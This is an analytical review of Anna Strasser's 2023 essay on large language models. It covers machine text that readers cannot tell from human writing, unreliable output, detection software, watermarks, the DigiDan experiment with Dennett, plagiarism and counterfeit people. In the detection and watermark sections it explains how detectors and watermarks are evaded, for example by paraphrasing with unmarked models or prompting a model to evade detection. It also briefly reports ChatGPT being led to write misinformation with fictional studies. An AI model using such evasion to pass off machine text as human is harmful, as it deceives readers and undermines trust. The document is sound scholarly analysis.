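# Anna Strasser on the pitfalls and advantages of large language models

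## What the essay argues, and when it was written

*On Pitfalls (and Advantages) of Sophisticated Large Language Models* is a February 2023 essay by the Berlin philosopher Anna Strasser about what follows when people can no longer tell machine-written text from human-written text. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that can write because it has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, runs on an LLM. Strasser discusses disputed authorship, new forms of plagiarism, machine imitations of real people, misinformation and misplaced trust. She covers the advantages in a section at the end.

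### Strasser and the date of the essay

Strasser had been working on artificial agents for about twenty years by then. According to *CV Anna Strasser* (2023), she received her doctorate from Freiburg in 2004 for a thesis on the cognition of artificial systems. The book of the same title came out in 2006. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, it develops a notion of "quasi-action" that is less demanding than the full philosophical notion of action, so that philosophers can classify the behaviour of machines without first deciding that machines act as people do. She went on to hold postdoctoral posts in Freiburg and Berlin, and in autumn 2018 she was a visiting fellow at Tufts University with the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. In January 2020 she founded the DenkWerkstatt Berlin, which organises philosophical events and publications, and she has been an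 associate researcher at LMU Munich since that autumn.

Strasser works on social cognition, the abilities people use to understand and deal with one another. On her page for the LMU group Cognition, Value and Behavior (*Anna Strasser, Ph.D.*), she describes herself as a freelance philosopher who asks whether the field's usual notions are too restrictive, and how far artificial systems may qualify as a new type of social agent. Her later work with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel continues this by examining "quasi-social" dealings with machines, which are neither mere tool use nor fully social. Her master's thesis of 2000, on reference in Donald Davidson's theory of meaning, dealt with how speakers use language to refer to the world. It is also relevant to the essay, because half of her 2023 case rests on the claim that machines do not use language that way.

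Strasser submitted the essay to the preprint server arXiv on 25 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's release. arXiv announced it in March, since its number is from that month and arXiv assigns numbers in the month of announcement, according to its help page *Availability of submissions*. Strasser wrote the essay before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and she writes mainly about GPT-3 and ChatGPT. She guessed that Microsoft's new chatbot for the Bing search engine would soon go offline, as had Galactica, a model for scientific writing that Meta withdrew within days. Microsoft instead kept its chatbot and renamed it Copilot.

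The essay appeared in print about thirteen months after Strasser submitted it, as chapter 10 of *Ethics in Online AI-Based Systems* (Caballé, Casas-Roma and Conesa, 2024), which Elsevier published on 10 April 2024. The chapter's title, *Pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models*, omits the original "On", although the publisher's table of contents keeps it. The abstract still opens with the same claims in the same order, with at most a minor difference in conjunctions.

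Language models and their use have changed a lot since Strasser wrote the essay, in philosophy as elsewhere. By October 2026, Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, could list AI-written articles in peer-reviewed philosophy journals, AI-written referee reports, and journals flooded with AI-generated submissions. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, finds many of those submissions to be of dubious quality but expects AI systems to drive a significant portion of philosophical research.

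### How a language model writes

A model works in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

p(next token | all tokens so far)

*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), a survey, classes language models, strictly speaking, as conditional probability models. The software around the model draws one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model computes, which is called sampling. The new token joins the text, and the model computes a new set of probabilities. In his teaching slides, *Large Language Models Fundamentals*, Pollin calls this loop "autoregressive", meaning that each prediction becomes part of the context for the next.

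Strasser dwells on the fact that a pocket calculator always gives 4 for 2 + 2, whereas a language model may "claim" 4 on one occasion and 5 on another. Sampling explains the difference. If, to use invented figures, a model gives "4" a probability of 97 per cent and "5" a probability of 2 per cent after "2 + 2 =", someone who asks a hundred times will get "5" about twice. An operator can favour the more likely tokens by lowering a setting called temperature, T. The software divides the model's raw score z for each token by T before turning the scores into probabilities, so each probability is proportional to exp(z/T). Halving T squares the ratio between any two probabilities, which reduces the chance of "5" to about 1 in 2,350. At the lower limit of T, the software always picks the most likely token, and the answer no longer changes from one run to the next.

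Consistent outputs can still be false. If the most likely continuation is a mistake, software that always picks the most likely continuation will produce that mistake every time. The calculator comparison therefore shows that the outputs are inconsistent, but not that they are unreliable about the world. Strasser bases that further claim on how models are trained. A program goes through a huge body of text and compares the model's predictions with the token that actually comes next. The penalty at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token, and the program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the average penalty. The formula doesn't measure truth, so a fact and a popular error count equally if they are equally common in the text. Much of the output is still correct because people often write what is true, but on Strasser's account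 its correctness is partly a matter of chance.

This leaves out a further round of training that OpenAI had already given ChatGPT by early 2023, in which human raters compared answers and their preferences shaped the weights. That training added a standard besides word frequency, though raters can prefer answers that aren't true.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, by the same procedure, on a smaller body of text, such as one author's works. This shifts the model's weights so that continuations typical of that author become more likely. The model then produces sentences in the author's manner, most of which the author never wrote, rather than looking up passages in the author's books. Strasser and her colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-3 on Dennett's works, with his cooperation. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) tested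 how well readers could tell the answers of this model, DigiDan, from Dennett's own. Strasser warns that a user without expertise may assume that everything such a model produces reflects what the author really thinks.

### The argument in steps

Strasser does not number her claims, and she moves between them freely. Put in order, they come to this:

1. **Indistinguishability.** Readers cannot be sure whether a person or a machine wrote a given text. No detection software settles the matter with complete reliability either, and the difficulty grows as the models improve.
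2. **Unreliability.** Machine-written text is often wrong, because models learn how people use words and not how the world is. They have no dependable way of checking their own statements.
3. Given indistinguishability, nobody can verify human authorship beyond doubt any longer. People can hand in a machine's text as their own, or pass a machine's words off as those of some real person.
4. Given unreliability, anyone who relies on a model without checking will sometimes believe something false, and perhaps act on it.
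5. Given both, falsehoods can circulate on a large scale in what looks like ordinary human writing. Strasser expects an "epistemological crisis", in which people no longer know what, or whom, to take as genuine.
6. Bans will not prevent this, since enforcing them in advance would take the detection that nobody has. She wants laws that require labels on machine-written text. She also considers watermarks, statistical patterns that a developer puts into a model's output so that software can recognise it later, but foresees an arms race with people who remove them.
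7. Experts who can check the output may still use a model as a "thinking tool", a source of raw material for their own ideas.

The conclusions in steps 3 and 4 do not depend on each other, and refuting one premise does not refute the other. Strasser puts more weight on indistinguishability, which she says is the primary source of the ethical problems. In the abstract, she attributes nearly all the problems she lists to it, from authorship to the mass spread of misinformation. She gives unreliability one sentence, about overreliance, which means trusting a model's output more than its reliability warrants.

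Whether that weighting is right depends on the harm. One way to test it is to remove each premise in turn. In one imagined case, every machine-written text carries a label that nobody can remove, but the models still make mistakes. In the other, the models never err by accident, but nobody can recognise their text as machine-written.

| Harm | With perfect labels | With no accidental errors |
|---|---|---|
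| Disputed authorship | disappears | remains |
| Counterfeits of people | largely disappear | remain |
| Plagiarism | remains in part | remains |
| Misinformation | shrinks | shrinks |
| Overreliance | remains | disappears |

Strasser's weighting fits the problems of authorship and counterfeits. An essay written by a chatbot is not the student's work, even if it is flawless, and a machine that stated Dennett's opinions correctly would still be a counterfeit if someone presented it as Dennett. The problem of overreliance, however, contradicts her weighting. One of Strasser's cases is a test in which GPT-3 advised a simulated patient to commit suicide. Labeling the advice as machine-generated would not have made it any safer, and people who ask ChatGPT a medical question already know that a machine is answering.

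The two repairs would only partly address the worry about plagiarism. Labels would deal with the concern that a writer can hide where a text came from. Neither repair would address the objection to how the models are made, which is that developers train them on other people's work.

Misinformation also comes in two kinds. Some is accidental and comes from unreliability, as when a model invents a reference and a reader passes it on. Some is deliberate. Strasser cites an independent researcher, Shawn Oakley, who got ChatGPT to write misinformation and support it with fictional studies. This doesn't depend on a model's mistakes, only on a model that follows instructions, and the resulting text is dangerous because it is cheap and looks like human work. Strasser's abstract treats misinformation as a consequence of indistinguishability, which fits Oakley's case better than the invented reference,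 but most of her discussion of misinformation is about accidental errors.

### Later changes to the argument

Strasser returned to the argument in *Why a careless use of AI tools may contribute to an epistemological crisis* (2025), an article about education with a much clearer structure. It gives unreliability and indistinguishability a section each and attributes the crisis to the two together. In 2023 she had derived the crisis chiefly from deep fakes, which make people doubt whether they are dealing with a real person. The later article adds that careful readers check a model's output against other sources, but those sources may also contain unchecked machine text, so the check is open to the same doubt. Strasser mentions mushroom-picking guides sold on Amazon, apparently written with AI, that described poisonous species as edible. A buyer would have no reason to suspect where the information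 came from.

The 2025 article also adds a harm that doesn't depend on either premise. People who let a machine summarise, argue and write for them may lose those skills or never acquire them, even if the machine is perfectly reliable and perfectly labelled. This harm is still relevant to the premises, because people need those skills to check a model's output.

Strasser has since taken a harder line on why models err. She now holds that invented facts are "a feature and not a bug" of the architecture, although she grants that hybrid systems with added checking procedures can filter them out. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a continuing dispute between philosophers who credit the models with human-like linguistic and cognitive capacities and those who attribute the same performance to shallow pattern matching. Strasser's 2023 essay is much closer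 to the second view. Her practical warning holds even if that view is wrong, because readers who cannot spot errors are at risk whatever causes them. But her forecast that overreliance will be a lasting danger depends on it. If models can learn how the world is from text and further training, they may become more reliable each year, which would weaken the forecast. If they cannot, better models will only make the remaining errors harder to notice.

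### What kind of text it is

The essay is a survey chapter. Strasser collects what others had found or feared by early 2023, citing papers in *Nature* and *Science*, articles in *The Atlantic*, *Wired* and the *Guardian*, blog posts, and an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. Several of the most striking cases come from the press, including a *TIME* investigation into Kenyan workers who earned less than two dollars an hour for labelling toxic text, and a report in *Der Spiegel* on a German mayor who believed that she was on a video call with Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Such reports can show that something has happened, but not how often it happens. Strasser has data of her own on only one question, whether people can tell a machine's text from a person's, and they come from the experiment with Dennett. Many of her other claims are forecasts, for example that readers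 "will" find this distinction harder and that a crisis "is to be expected".

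## Telling machine-written text from human text

Strasser's first premise conflates two claims. The weaker is that nobody can tell with certainty whether a person or a machine wrote a text. The stronger is that machine text is becoming indistinguishable from human text, so that readers and software would do no better than guessing. Her conclusions about authorship need only the weaker claim, because a student accused of using ChatGPT can deny it as long as some doubt remains. She also expects a general crisis of trust, but that would require more than a lack of certainty, because people manage quite well with evidence that is usually right.

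Strasser bases the premise on three experiments with human readers and one piece of detection software. She also predicts that telling machine-written text from human text will get harder once GPT-4 is released, and that soon even expertise in a subject will probably not help reliably.

### Readers without special knowledge

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, paid 780 online workers to judge five texts each. The texts were stories, local news articles or recipes of a little over 100 words, some written by people and some by GPT-2 or its successor GPT-3. Guessing would have given 50 per cent accuracy. Workers who read GPT-2's texts were right 58 per cent of the time, and those who read GPT-3's were right 50 per cent of the time. The researchers then tried three kinds of brief training on new groups. The best, three practice texts with the answers explained,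 brought accuracy on GPT-3 to 55 per cent overall and 57 per cent for stories, the highest figure for any kind of text. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers had found that people were 52 per cent accurate on GPT-3's news articles.

Strasser reads the drop from 58 to 50 per cent as a sign that detection gets harder as models grow. That is reasonable, although it compares only two models. The workers also had a poor idea of what to look for. They mostly cited spelling, grammar and style, which GPT-3 handled well, and two thirds of their guesses in the GPT-3 groups were "human". Clark and colleagues were therefore partly measuring how far people in 2021 underestimated the machines.

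### The Dennett experiment

The experiment with Daniel Dennett tested much better informed readers. According to *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Strasser and her colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles, about three million tokens, and ran through the material four times. They asked Dennett ten questions, on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God, and his answers ran from 40 to 122 words. They then asked the fine-tuned model, DigiDan, the same questions and collected four answers to each.

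They discarded machine-written answers that were much shorter than Dennett's, one that described his view in the third person and one that might have caused offence, but did not select for quality. They cut the rest to length at the end of a sentence and made the quotation marks and dashes uniform so that typography would not reveal the author. Participants saw all five answers to a question in random order and had to pick Dennett's, so the chance rate was 20 per cent. They also rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how much it resembled what Dennett might say. The ordinary participants, most of whom had never heard of him, instead rated the resemblance to "a real human philosopher", and answered five questions rather than ten.

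| Group | Participants | Correct picks | Mean rating, Dennett | Mean rating, DigiDan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 98 | 1.20 of 5 (24%) | 3.11 | 3.08 |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 4.81 of 10 (48%) | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 5.08 of 10 (51%) | 3.73 | 2.34 |

The researchers had predicted that the experts would get at least 80 per cent right. The ordinary participants scored 24 per cent, which was not significantly different from guessing. More surprisingly, deep knowledge of Dennett added little. The experts and the blog readers scored almost the same, although 68 per cent of the experts had read more than a thousand pages of his work, compared with 18 per cent of the blog readers.

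The experts reached even 51 per cent partly because of an accidental clue. They did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers (80 per cent correct) and Jerry Fodor (76 per cent). Dennett knew both men and called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while DigiDan nearly always used their surnames, and some participants noticed. On the other eight questions the experts averaged 44 per cent.

The experts did worst on the question of whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs. Dennett had replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs, because they cannot act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". Five of the 25 experts picked this answer. Eleven picked one in which DigiDan credited some existing robots with beliefs and mentioned the work of Rodney Brooks at MIT, and eight picked another of DigiDan's answers. Ordinary participants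 did better than the experts, with 18 of 47 choosing Dennett's answer. This is probably because the experts knew his early work, which can be read as readily attributing beliefs to machines. Dennett later said he wished he had added a sentence about chess computers, which he did regard as very limited agents. The experts were therefore judging which answer fitted Dennett's published views, and a machine trained on those views can sometimes produce a better fit than a short, joking reply from Dennett himself. On the free will question, eleven experts chose one of the machine's answers and eight chose Dennett's.

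The experiment's limits matter for Strasser's use of it. The answers were short, so nobody had to sustain an argument over several pages, and participants could not ask follow-up questions. The researchers stress that it was not a Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden human and a hidden machine, and they assumed that Dennett experts would have identified DigiDan in a proper Turing test.

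The experts did far better than chance, choosing Dennett's answer about four times as often as the average machine answer. This supports Strasser's claim that experts cannot be certain which answer is his, but it counts against the claim that the texts were indistinguishable, unless that claim is limited to people who didn't know the author.

### People against newer models

Since then, machines have become much better at passing as human in conversation. In Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), judges exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. In earlier tests of this kind, judges had caught older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. In the new study, they took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games, significantly worse than if they had guessed.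 Dolan's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026) describes a follow-up with 15-minute conversations, in which judges took GPT-5 for the human 59 per cent of the time.

These figures depend on an instruction to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without it, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in only 36 per cent of games. Bergen suggests in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. But anyone who wants to deceive people can write the instruction.

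An invented young person is also easier to imitate than Daniel Dennett. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that short tests judged by strangers show only whether a machine resembles humans in general, not how well it imitates a particular person. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues tested that directly in *Who are you?* (2026), with a system that drew on ten years of one researcher's private messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with the researcher and the system together, and picked the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. In another ten rounds the system competed against a friend who was imitating the researcher, and judges picked the system seven times. Neither result differs significantly from chance, but with so few rounds the test could have missed quite a large difference. Thirteen out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 41 to 85 per cent.

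Wellyanto and colleagues also summarise the Individual Turing Test, a study in which imitations of a volunteer failed to fool acquaintances but did far better with strangers. The Dennett experiment shows a similar difference between people who know the author and people who don't. In the Individual Turing Test, fine-tuning, the only method used for DigiDan, captured the volunteer's everyday style better, whereas systems that looked up stored messages did better on opinions and preferences.

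People who regularly use language models for writing can recognise longer machine-written prose very well. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, collected 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had language models write a counterpart to each under the same title. Four people who rarely used such models, or never used them for writing, caught 57 per cent of the machine articles but also flagged about 52 per cent of the human ones, which is close to guessing, though they were confident in their answers. Five people who regularly used models for writing and editing caught 93 per cent of the machine articles in the first round and rarely flagged a human one. The majority vote of these five misclassified only one of the 300 articles.

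The participants received no training or feedback. They looked for formulaic structure, vaguely optimistic endings, and words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They noticed that human journalists keep writing "says" where a model uses "notes" or "explains".

The sample was small and favourable, since Russell and colleagues tested five people, found one who was almost perfect, and recruited four more with a similar background. One of the resulting five caught only 17 per cent of the articles by o1-pro, the newest model in the study, and none of those that o1-pro wrote under instructions designed to evade detection. This failure did not show in the group's majority vote, but a teacher or an editor usually judges a text alone.

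Jones and Bergen found that frequent chatbot use did not make their judges more accurate. This need not contradict Russell's study, because a typical conversation in Jones and Bergen's test had eight messages and offered few of the clues that a whole article does. Using a chatbot is also different from editing its prose for a living, and two of the four readers who did poorly in Russell's study might well have called themselves regular users.

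Strasser's forecast has therefore come true for conversation. Ordinary readers of prose were already guessing in 2021, so their ability to tell the difference could hardly get worse. The forecast had not come true for experienced readers by early 2025, at least on magazine-style articles by models of that period. Strasser expected expertise in a subject to stop helping, and the Dennett experiment gives her some support. Russell's readers benefited instead from familiarity with how the machines write, which few people had much of when she made her forecast.

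### Detection software

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, introduced the detection program that Strasser discusses. She explains it by saying that a model gives a high probability to its own text and a lower one to human text. That is an older and cruder method, which Mitchell and colleagues used as a point of comparison. DetectGPT compares a text with slightly altered versions of itself, and *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) divides the procedure into three steps:

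1. **Perturb.** A second model replaces about 15 per cent of the words, two at a time, and repeats this to produce up to 100 altered versions.
2. **Score.** The model under suspicion computes the probability of the original and of each altered version.
3. **Compare.** The program subtracts the average log probability of the altered versions from that of the original:

d = log p(original) − average log p(altered versions)

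A model draws tokens according to its own probabilities, so most changes to machine text make it less probable, and d is clearly above zero. Human authors don't choose words by the model's probabilities, so some changes make their text more probable and others less, and d stays near zero. The program flags a text as machine-written when d, adjusted for how much the altered versions vary, exceeds a chosen threshold.

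Strasser reports that this method told human from machine text "in over 95% of the cases". The original figure is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.95. This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen machine text higher than a randomly chosen human text, not the share of texts it classifies correctly. A teacher with a single essay has no pair to compare and must rely on a threshold. If the scores of both kinds of text follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 means that the best threshold classifies about 88 per cent of texts correctly when half are machine-written.

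The 0.95 figure also applies to news articles by GPT-NeoX, a smaller model than GPT-3. For GPT-3, Mitchell and colleagues measured 0.84 to 0.87, depending on the kind of text. On the same assumption, that corresponds to an accuracy of 76 to 79 per cent. The software of early 2023 was therefore weaker than Strasser believed, and her argument that nobody could rely on it was stronger than she presented it.

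Strasser was also right to worry that the method is tied to one model. It needs the probabilities that the suspected model computes, which ChatGPT did not make available, and it worked less well when Mitchell and colleagues scored texts with a different model. Her other worry was that users can change how a model samples tokens. They tested two settings that restrict sampling to more likely tokens, and both made detection slightly easier.

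Suppose, though, that a detector really was right 95 per cent of the time. It could still flag human work as machine-written (a false positive) or pass machine text as human (a false negative). Say that 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written and that the detector errs 5 per cent of the time each way. It would flag 95 of the machine-written essays and 45 of the 900 that students wrote themselves, so almost a third of the 140 flagged essays would be human work. This proportion depends heavily on how common cheating is. If half of the essays were machine-written, the detector would flag 475 of those and 25 of the students' own, and only one flagged essay in 20 would be human work.

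Commercial detectors had improved a great deal by 2025. Strasser mentions that the first version of one of them, GPTZero, took all 40 of DigiDan's answers for human writing. Russell and colleagues ran a later version on their 300 articles, along with a competitor called Pangram:

| Detector | Machine articles caught | Caught when written to evade detection | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
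| Majority of five experienced readers | 99% | 100% | 0 of 150 |
| Pangram | 98% | 90% | 3 of 150 |
| GPTZero | about 85% | 47% | 1 of 150 |

At Pangram's rates, the 1,000 essays would lead to 98 correct accusations and 18 false ones. Eighteen is much better than 45, but still bad for the writers falsely accused. The rates are uncertain, because three errors in 150 articles are consistent with a false-positive rate anywhere from about 0.4 to almost 6 per cent. They also come from professionally edited journalism, and student essays may give different results.

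Strasser's forecast was therefore wrong about software detecting ordinary machine text, at least up to the models of 2024. The same study also provides some evidence in her favour. GPTZero caught every article by GPT-4o but only 77 per cent of those by the newer o1-pro. Fast-DetectGPT, the successor to DetectGPT, also caught all the GPT-4o articles, but only 57 per cent after the researchers had a model paraphrase them. This looks much like the arms race she predicted, with the best detectors ahead for now. None of the articles came from a model fine-tuned on a single author, as DigiDan was, so the results don't show how well detectors would catch a deliberate imitation.

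### Watermarks

A developer can make detection much easier by marking a model's text as the model generates it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) proposes a method that Strasser discusses. Before each new token, the software seeds a random number generator with the preceding token and uses it to split the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list. It then slightly raises the raw scores of the green tokens, so the model chooses them more often when many words would fit, and a reader sees nothing unusual. The increase changes nothing when only one continuation makes sense, as with "Obama" after "Barack".

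Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists from the text alone and count the green tokens. If each list holds half the vocabulary, a person who knows nothing of the rule will hit green about half the time. For a text of n tokens with g green ones, the z-score gives the distance from that expectation in standard deviations:

z-score = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2)

In a text of 200 tokens, about 150 words, the expected number is 100. If the software finds 140, the z-score is 40 / 7.07, or about 5.7. The odds of a person reaching that score by chance are below one in 100 million. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when the score exceeds 4, which should produce about three false positives in 100,000 human texts. At that threshold they detected 98.4 per cent of 200-token watermarked texts. Most of the texts they missed were highly predictable, often near copies of existing text,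 so the model had little choice of words.

In the example, this would reduce the average number of false accusations against the honest students from 45 to 0.03 across their 900 essays. To remove the mark from a long text, someone would have to change roughly a quarter of the tokens, even if they knew the rule.

But watermarking works only on text from models whose developers have installed it, and Strasser rightly objects that we can't assume all of them will. A student who wants to cheat can choose a model without a watermark, and anyone who runs an openly available model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. People can also have an unmarked model reword a marked text, which may replace enough tokens to bring the score below the threshold. As more people learn which models carry a watermark, the software will increasingly catch only those who didn't think to avoid it.

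## Authorship, plagiarism and counterfeits of people

### Proving who wrote a text

Even a good detector flags some honest writers, and Strasser begins her list of ethical consequences with them. She argues that unless somebody watches an author at work, nobody can be certain from the text alone that a person wrote it. An accused author may therefore be unable to refute the charge. Drafts and version history are useful evidence, but a cheat can produce them too by slowly typing out a chatbot's essay and revising it along the way.

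However, few institutions demand proof beyond doubt, and many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities. Convincing drafts will therefore usually clear a student. This low standard also puts students who kept no drafts at risk, because a detector's result may be enough to find them guilty.

How much uncertain authorship matters depends on what a text is for. A mathematician who signs a proof answers for its errors, and referees can check it without knowing who or what wrote it. But a teacher reads an exam essay to find out what the student can do, and if a machine wrote it, the teacher doesn't learn that, however good the essay is.

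Journals have mostly focused on responsibility. In January 2023, shortly before Strasser posted her essay, *Nature* and *Science* ruled that a language model cannot be an author. *Nature*'s reason was that authors must answer for their work, which a model cannot do. Mathematicians took the same position in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* of June 2026, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. The declaration lists among the field's values that specific authors take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness. According to The Next Web, it also calls for mathematicians to disclose all use of AI tools and to refuse authorship to AI systems.

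Disclosure of AI use has quickly become common. Abrishami, in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of mathematics preprints disclosing it rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, when 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution. Authors can also credit a model indirectly. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, in *What does generative AI mean for science?*, describe a physics paper of February 2026 that named the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, which at least gives readers a person to hold responsible.

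But a disclosure is only as reliable as the person who writes it. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements, and opens with an example that lists several uses of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, such as searching for legal precedents and recalling half-forgotten words, and then says that a human did all the writing. On Strasser's account, nobody can verify that last statement. An outsider can do little more than ask. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked a week's new papers in two fields of mathematics for such statements, and also wrote to authors about their duty to report their methods.

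Strasser thinks universities might return to in-person exams where a text has to show what someone can do. The University of Sydney has partly done this since 2025 by distinguishing supervised assessments, in which teachers can exclude AI, from open ones, in which students may use it. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose a similar change in hiring and graduate education, giving more weight to talks, oral examinations and mentoring and less to papers.

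Strasser saw that this would not work for the mass of texts people exchange electronically. For those she asks for new "chains of trust", but she doesn't say what they would look like. In computing, the term means a series of guarantees in which each party vouches for the next. Similarly, a supervisor who has watched a student develop an argument could vouch for the student to an editor who knows the supervisor. Such a chain would put newcomers at a disadvantage, since nobody can vouch for them yet.

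### Plagiarism without copied words

Plagiarism software mainly looks for matching strings of words, and a language model usually writes new sentences. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* reports two checks of whether DigiDan's sentences were new. The researchers first added Dennett's works to the comparison texts in Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and ran DigiDan's answers through it. Turnitin found a similarity of 5 per cent, and anything below 10 to 15 per cent is ordinary for honest work. It flagged no passage as similar to the training texts.

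Turnitin's method is secret, so the researchers also ran a simpler search. They checked DigiDan's answers (3,240 words) for strings of six or more words that also appear in the training text (about two million words), and found 21. The longest has 11 words and contains the title of one of Dennett's books. Most of the others are stock phrases such as "of course it begs the question". Several overlap, so the 21 strings come from about 13 separate phrases.

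DigiDan repeated Dennett's phrasing more than Dennett himself did. Its answers contained 124 different five-word strings that also occur in the training texts, or about 38 per 1,000 words. Dennett's own answers contained 18, or about 24 per 1,000. The researchers suggest that DigiDan may be a "supernormal" Dennett, more prone to use his favourite phrases than he was.

These checks can't show whether DigiDan's output contains borrowed ideas. Strasser calls it "at least arguable" that a fine-tuned model's output is plagiarism, because it draws on an author's ideas without acknowledgement. Standard definitions support her. The US government's definition of research misconduct, for instance, covers taking another person's ideas or words without credit. But a model can't claim credit, so only a person who presents its output can be the plagiarist. Strasser and her colleagues always labelled DigiDan's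 answers as machine-generated, and anyone who knew what the model was also knew whose ideas it drew on.

With a general-purpose model, users often can't tell whose idea they are getting. The *Leiden Declaration* says that models trained on published work frequently fail to cite the human work behind their output. People do this too. A philosopher who read Dennett at 20 may repeat one of his arguments at 50 and sincerely believe it is new. Colleagues usually forgive that if the philosopher made a reasonable effort to find earlier work. Someone who publishes an idea from a model should make at least the same effort, and arguably a greater one, because they know they didn't think of it themselves.

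Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) also use "plagiarism" in a different sense. In *How far can we get in creating a digital replica of a philosopher?*, they call it "arguably a new form of plagiarism" when students hand in a model's output as their own work. The main wrong there is deceiving the teacher, which would be just as serious if the output owed nothing to any particular author.

### Consent and copyright

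Strasser and her colleagues asked Dennett's permission before they fine-tuned a model, DigiDan, on his works. They agreed that he would have the final say over who could use it and which of its outputs they could publish. In *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, Karpus and Strasser (2025) add that no third party would get access to DigiDan and that it would not outlive Dennett. The team deleted it after he died in April 2024.

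His consent covered only the three million tokens of fine-tuning material. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 on text from a collection of 499 billion tokens, and Strasser's team had no way of asking the people who wrote it for consent. Dead authors cannot be asked either. The team used English translations of Kant for one of their pilot models, and they see no special difficulty with works in the public domain. They are less sure whether it is fair for a researcher to buy books by a recent author whose heirs hold the copyright, fine-tune a model on them and publish the output.

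Courts have so far given partial answers. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training on copyrighted books was fair use in the cases before them. One held that fair use did not cover Anthropic's library of pirated books, and the other warned that training without permission would often be illegal. EU law lets companies copy published works for data mining unless the rights holder has opted out, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training material. A US appeals court confirmed in March 2025 that a model's output can be copyrighted only if it has a human author, which was already the Copyright Office's position when Strasser wrote.

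Copyright would do little to stop someone from building a replica from another person's search history or shopping records. Karpus and Strasser therefore ask whether people should have a legal right to decide if others may use data about their psychology to build a replica.

### Counterfeit people and counterfeit money

Strasser considers a replica a counterfeit when it speaks on behalf of the person whose data went into it, or when someone presents its output as that person's views. She credits the idea to Dennett, who developed it in "The Problem With Counterfeit People" (*The Atlantic*, May 2023). A forged banknote harms others besides the person who accepts it, because once forgeries are common, people distrust genuine notes too. States therefore punish those who knowingly pass on forged notes as well as those who print them.

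Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes Dennett's call for a ban on making counterfeit people and on "passing along" such counterfeits. He wanted "horrific penalties" for disabling watermarks, and he wanted companies to be liable for any misuse of their products. Phones and computers would warn their users of fakes, by analogy with the hidden pattern on banknotes that stops many photocopiers from copying them. His term is broader than Strasser's because it also covers machines that pose as people who never existed, whereas she is mainly concerned with imitations of a particular person.

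Some philosophers thought Dennett had contradicted himself. He had long argued for the "intentional stance", the view that it is right to ascribe beliefs to a system to the extent that this helps predict its behaviour. Commenters on Daily Nous asked how he could then call a convincing machine a fake. Noetic Engines' *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* finds a similar tension with his rejection of philosophical zombies, imagined beings that behave exactly like conscious people but lack consciousness.

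Other commenters replied that a machine shouldn't pose as a human even if it has beliefs. The comparison with money supports them, because even a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery if the central bank didn't issue it.

Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called Dennett's essay alarmist. Strasser's own examples, from a few months earlier, do not justify much alarm either:

- **Replika.** This chatbot app grew out of a private project by Eugenia Kuyda, who fed her saved conversations with a dead friend into an AI system. Kuyda knew that she was talking to a machine.
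- **Made to Measure.** The Berlin artists' collective Laokoon reconstructed a stranger's life from five years of anonymised Google searches and filmed it with an actress. The woman whose data they had used found the result strikingly accurate, and broke off a meeting with the actress when she could no longer separate her own memories from the script. This is good evidence of how much search data can reveal, at least about one person, but the artists turned the data into a character themselves.
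- **Chomsky vs Chomsky.** Visitors to this virtual-reality work could question an artificial Noam Chomsky. The project made clear from the start that it was artificial, and some of its answers were prewritten texts that certain keywords triggered.

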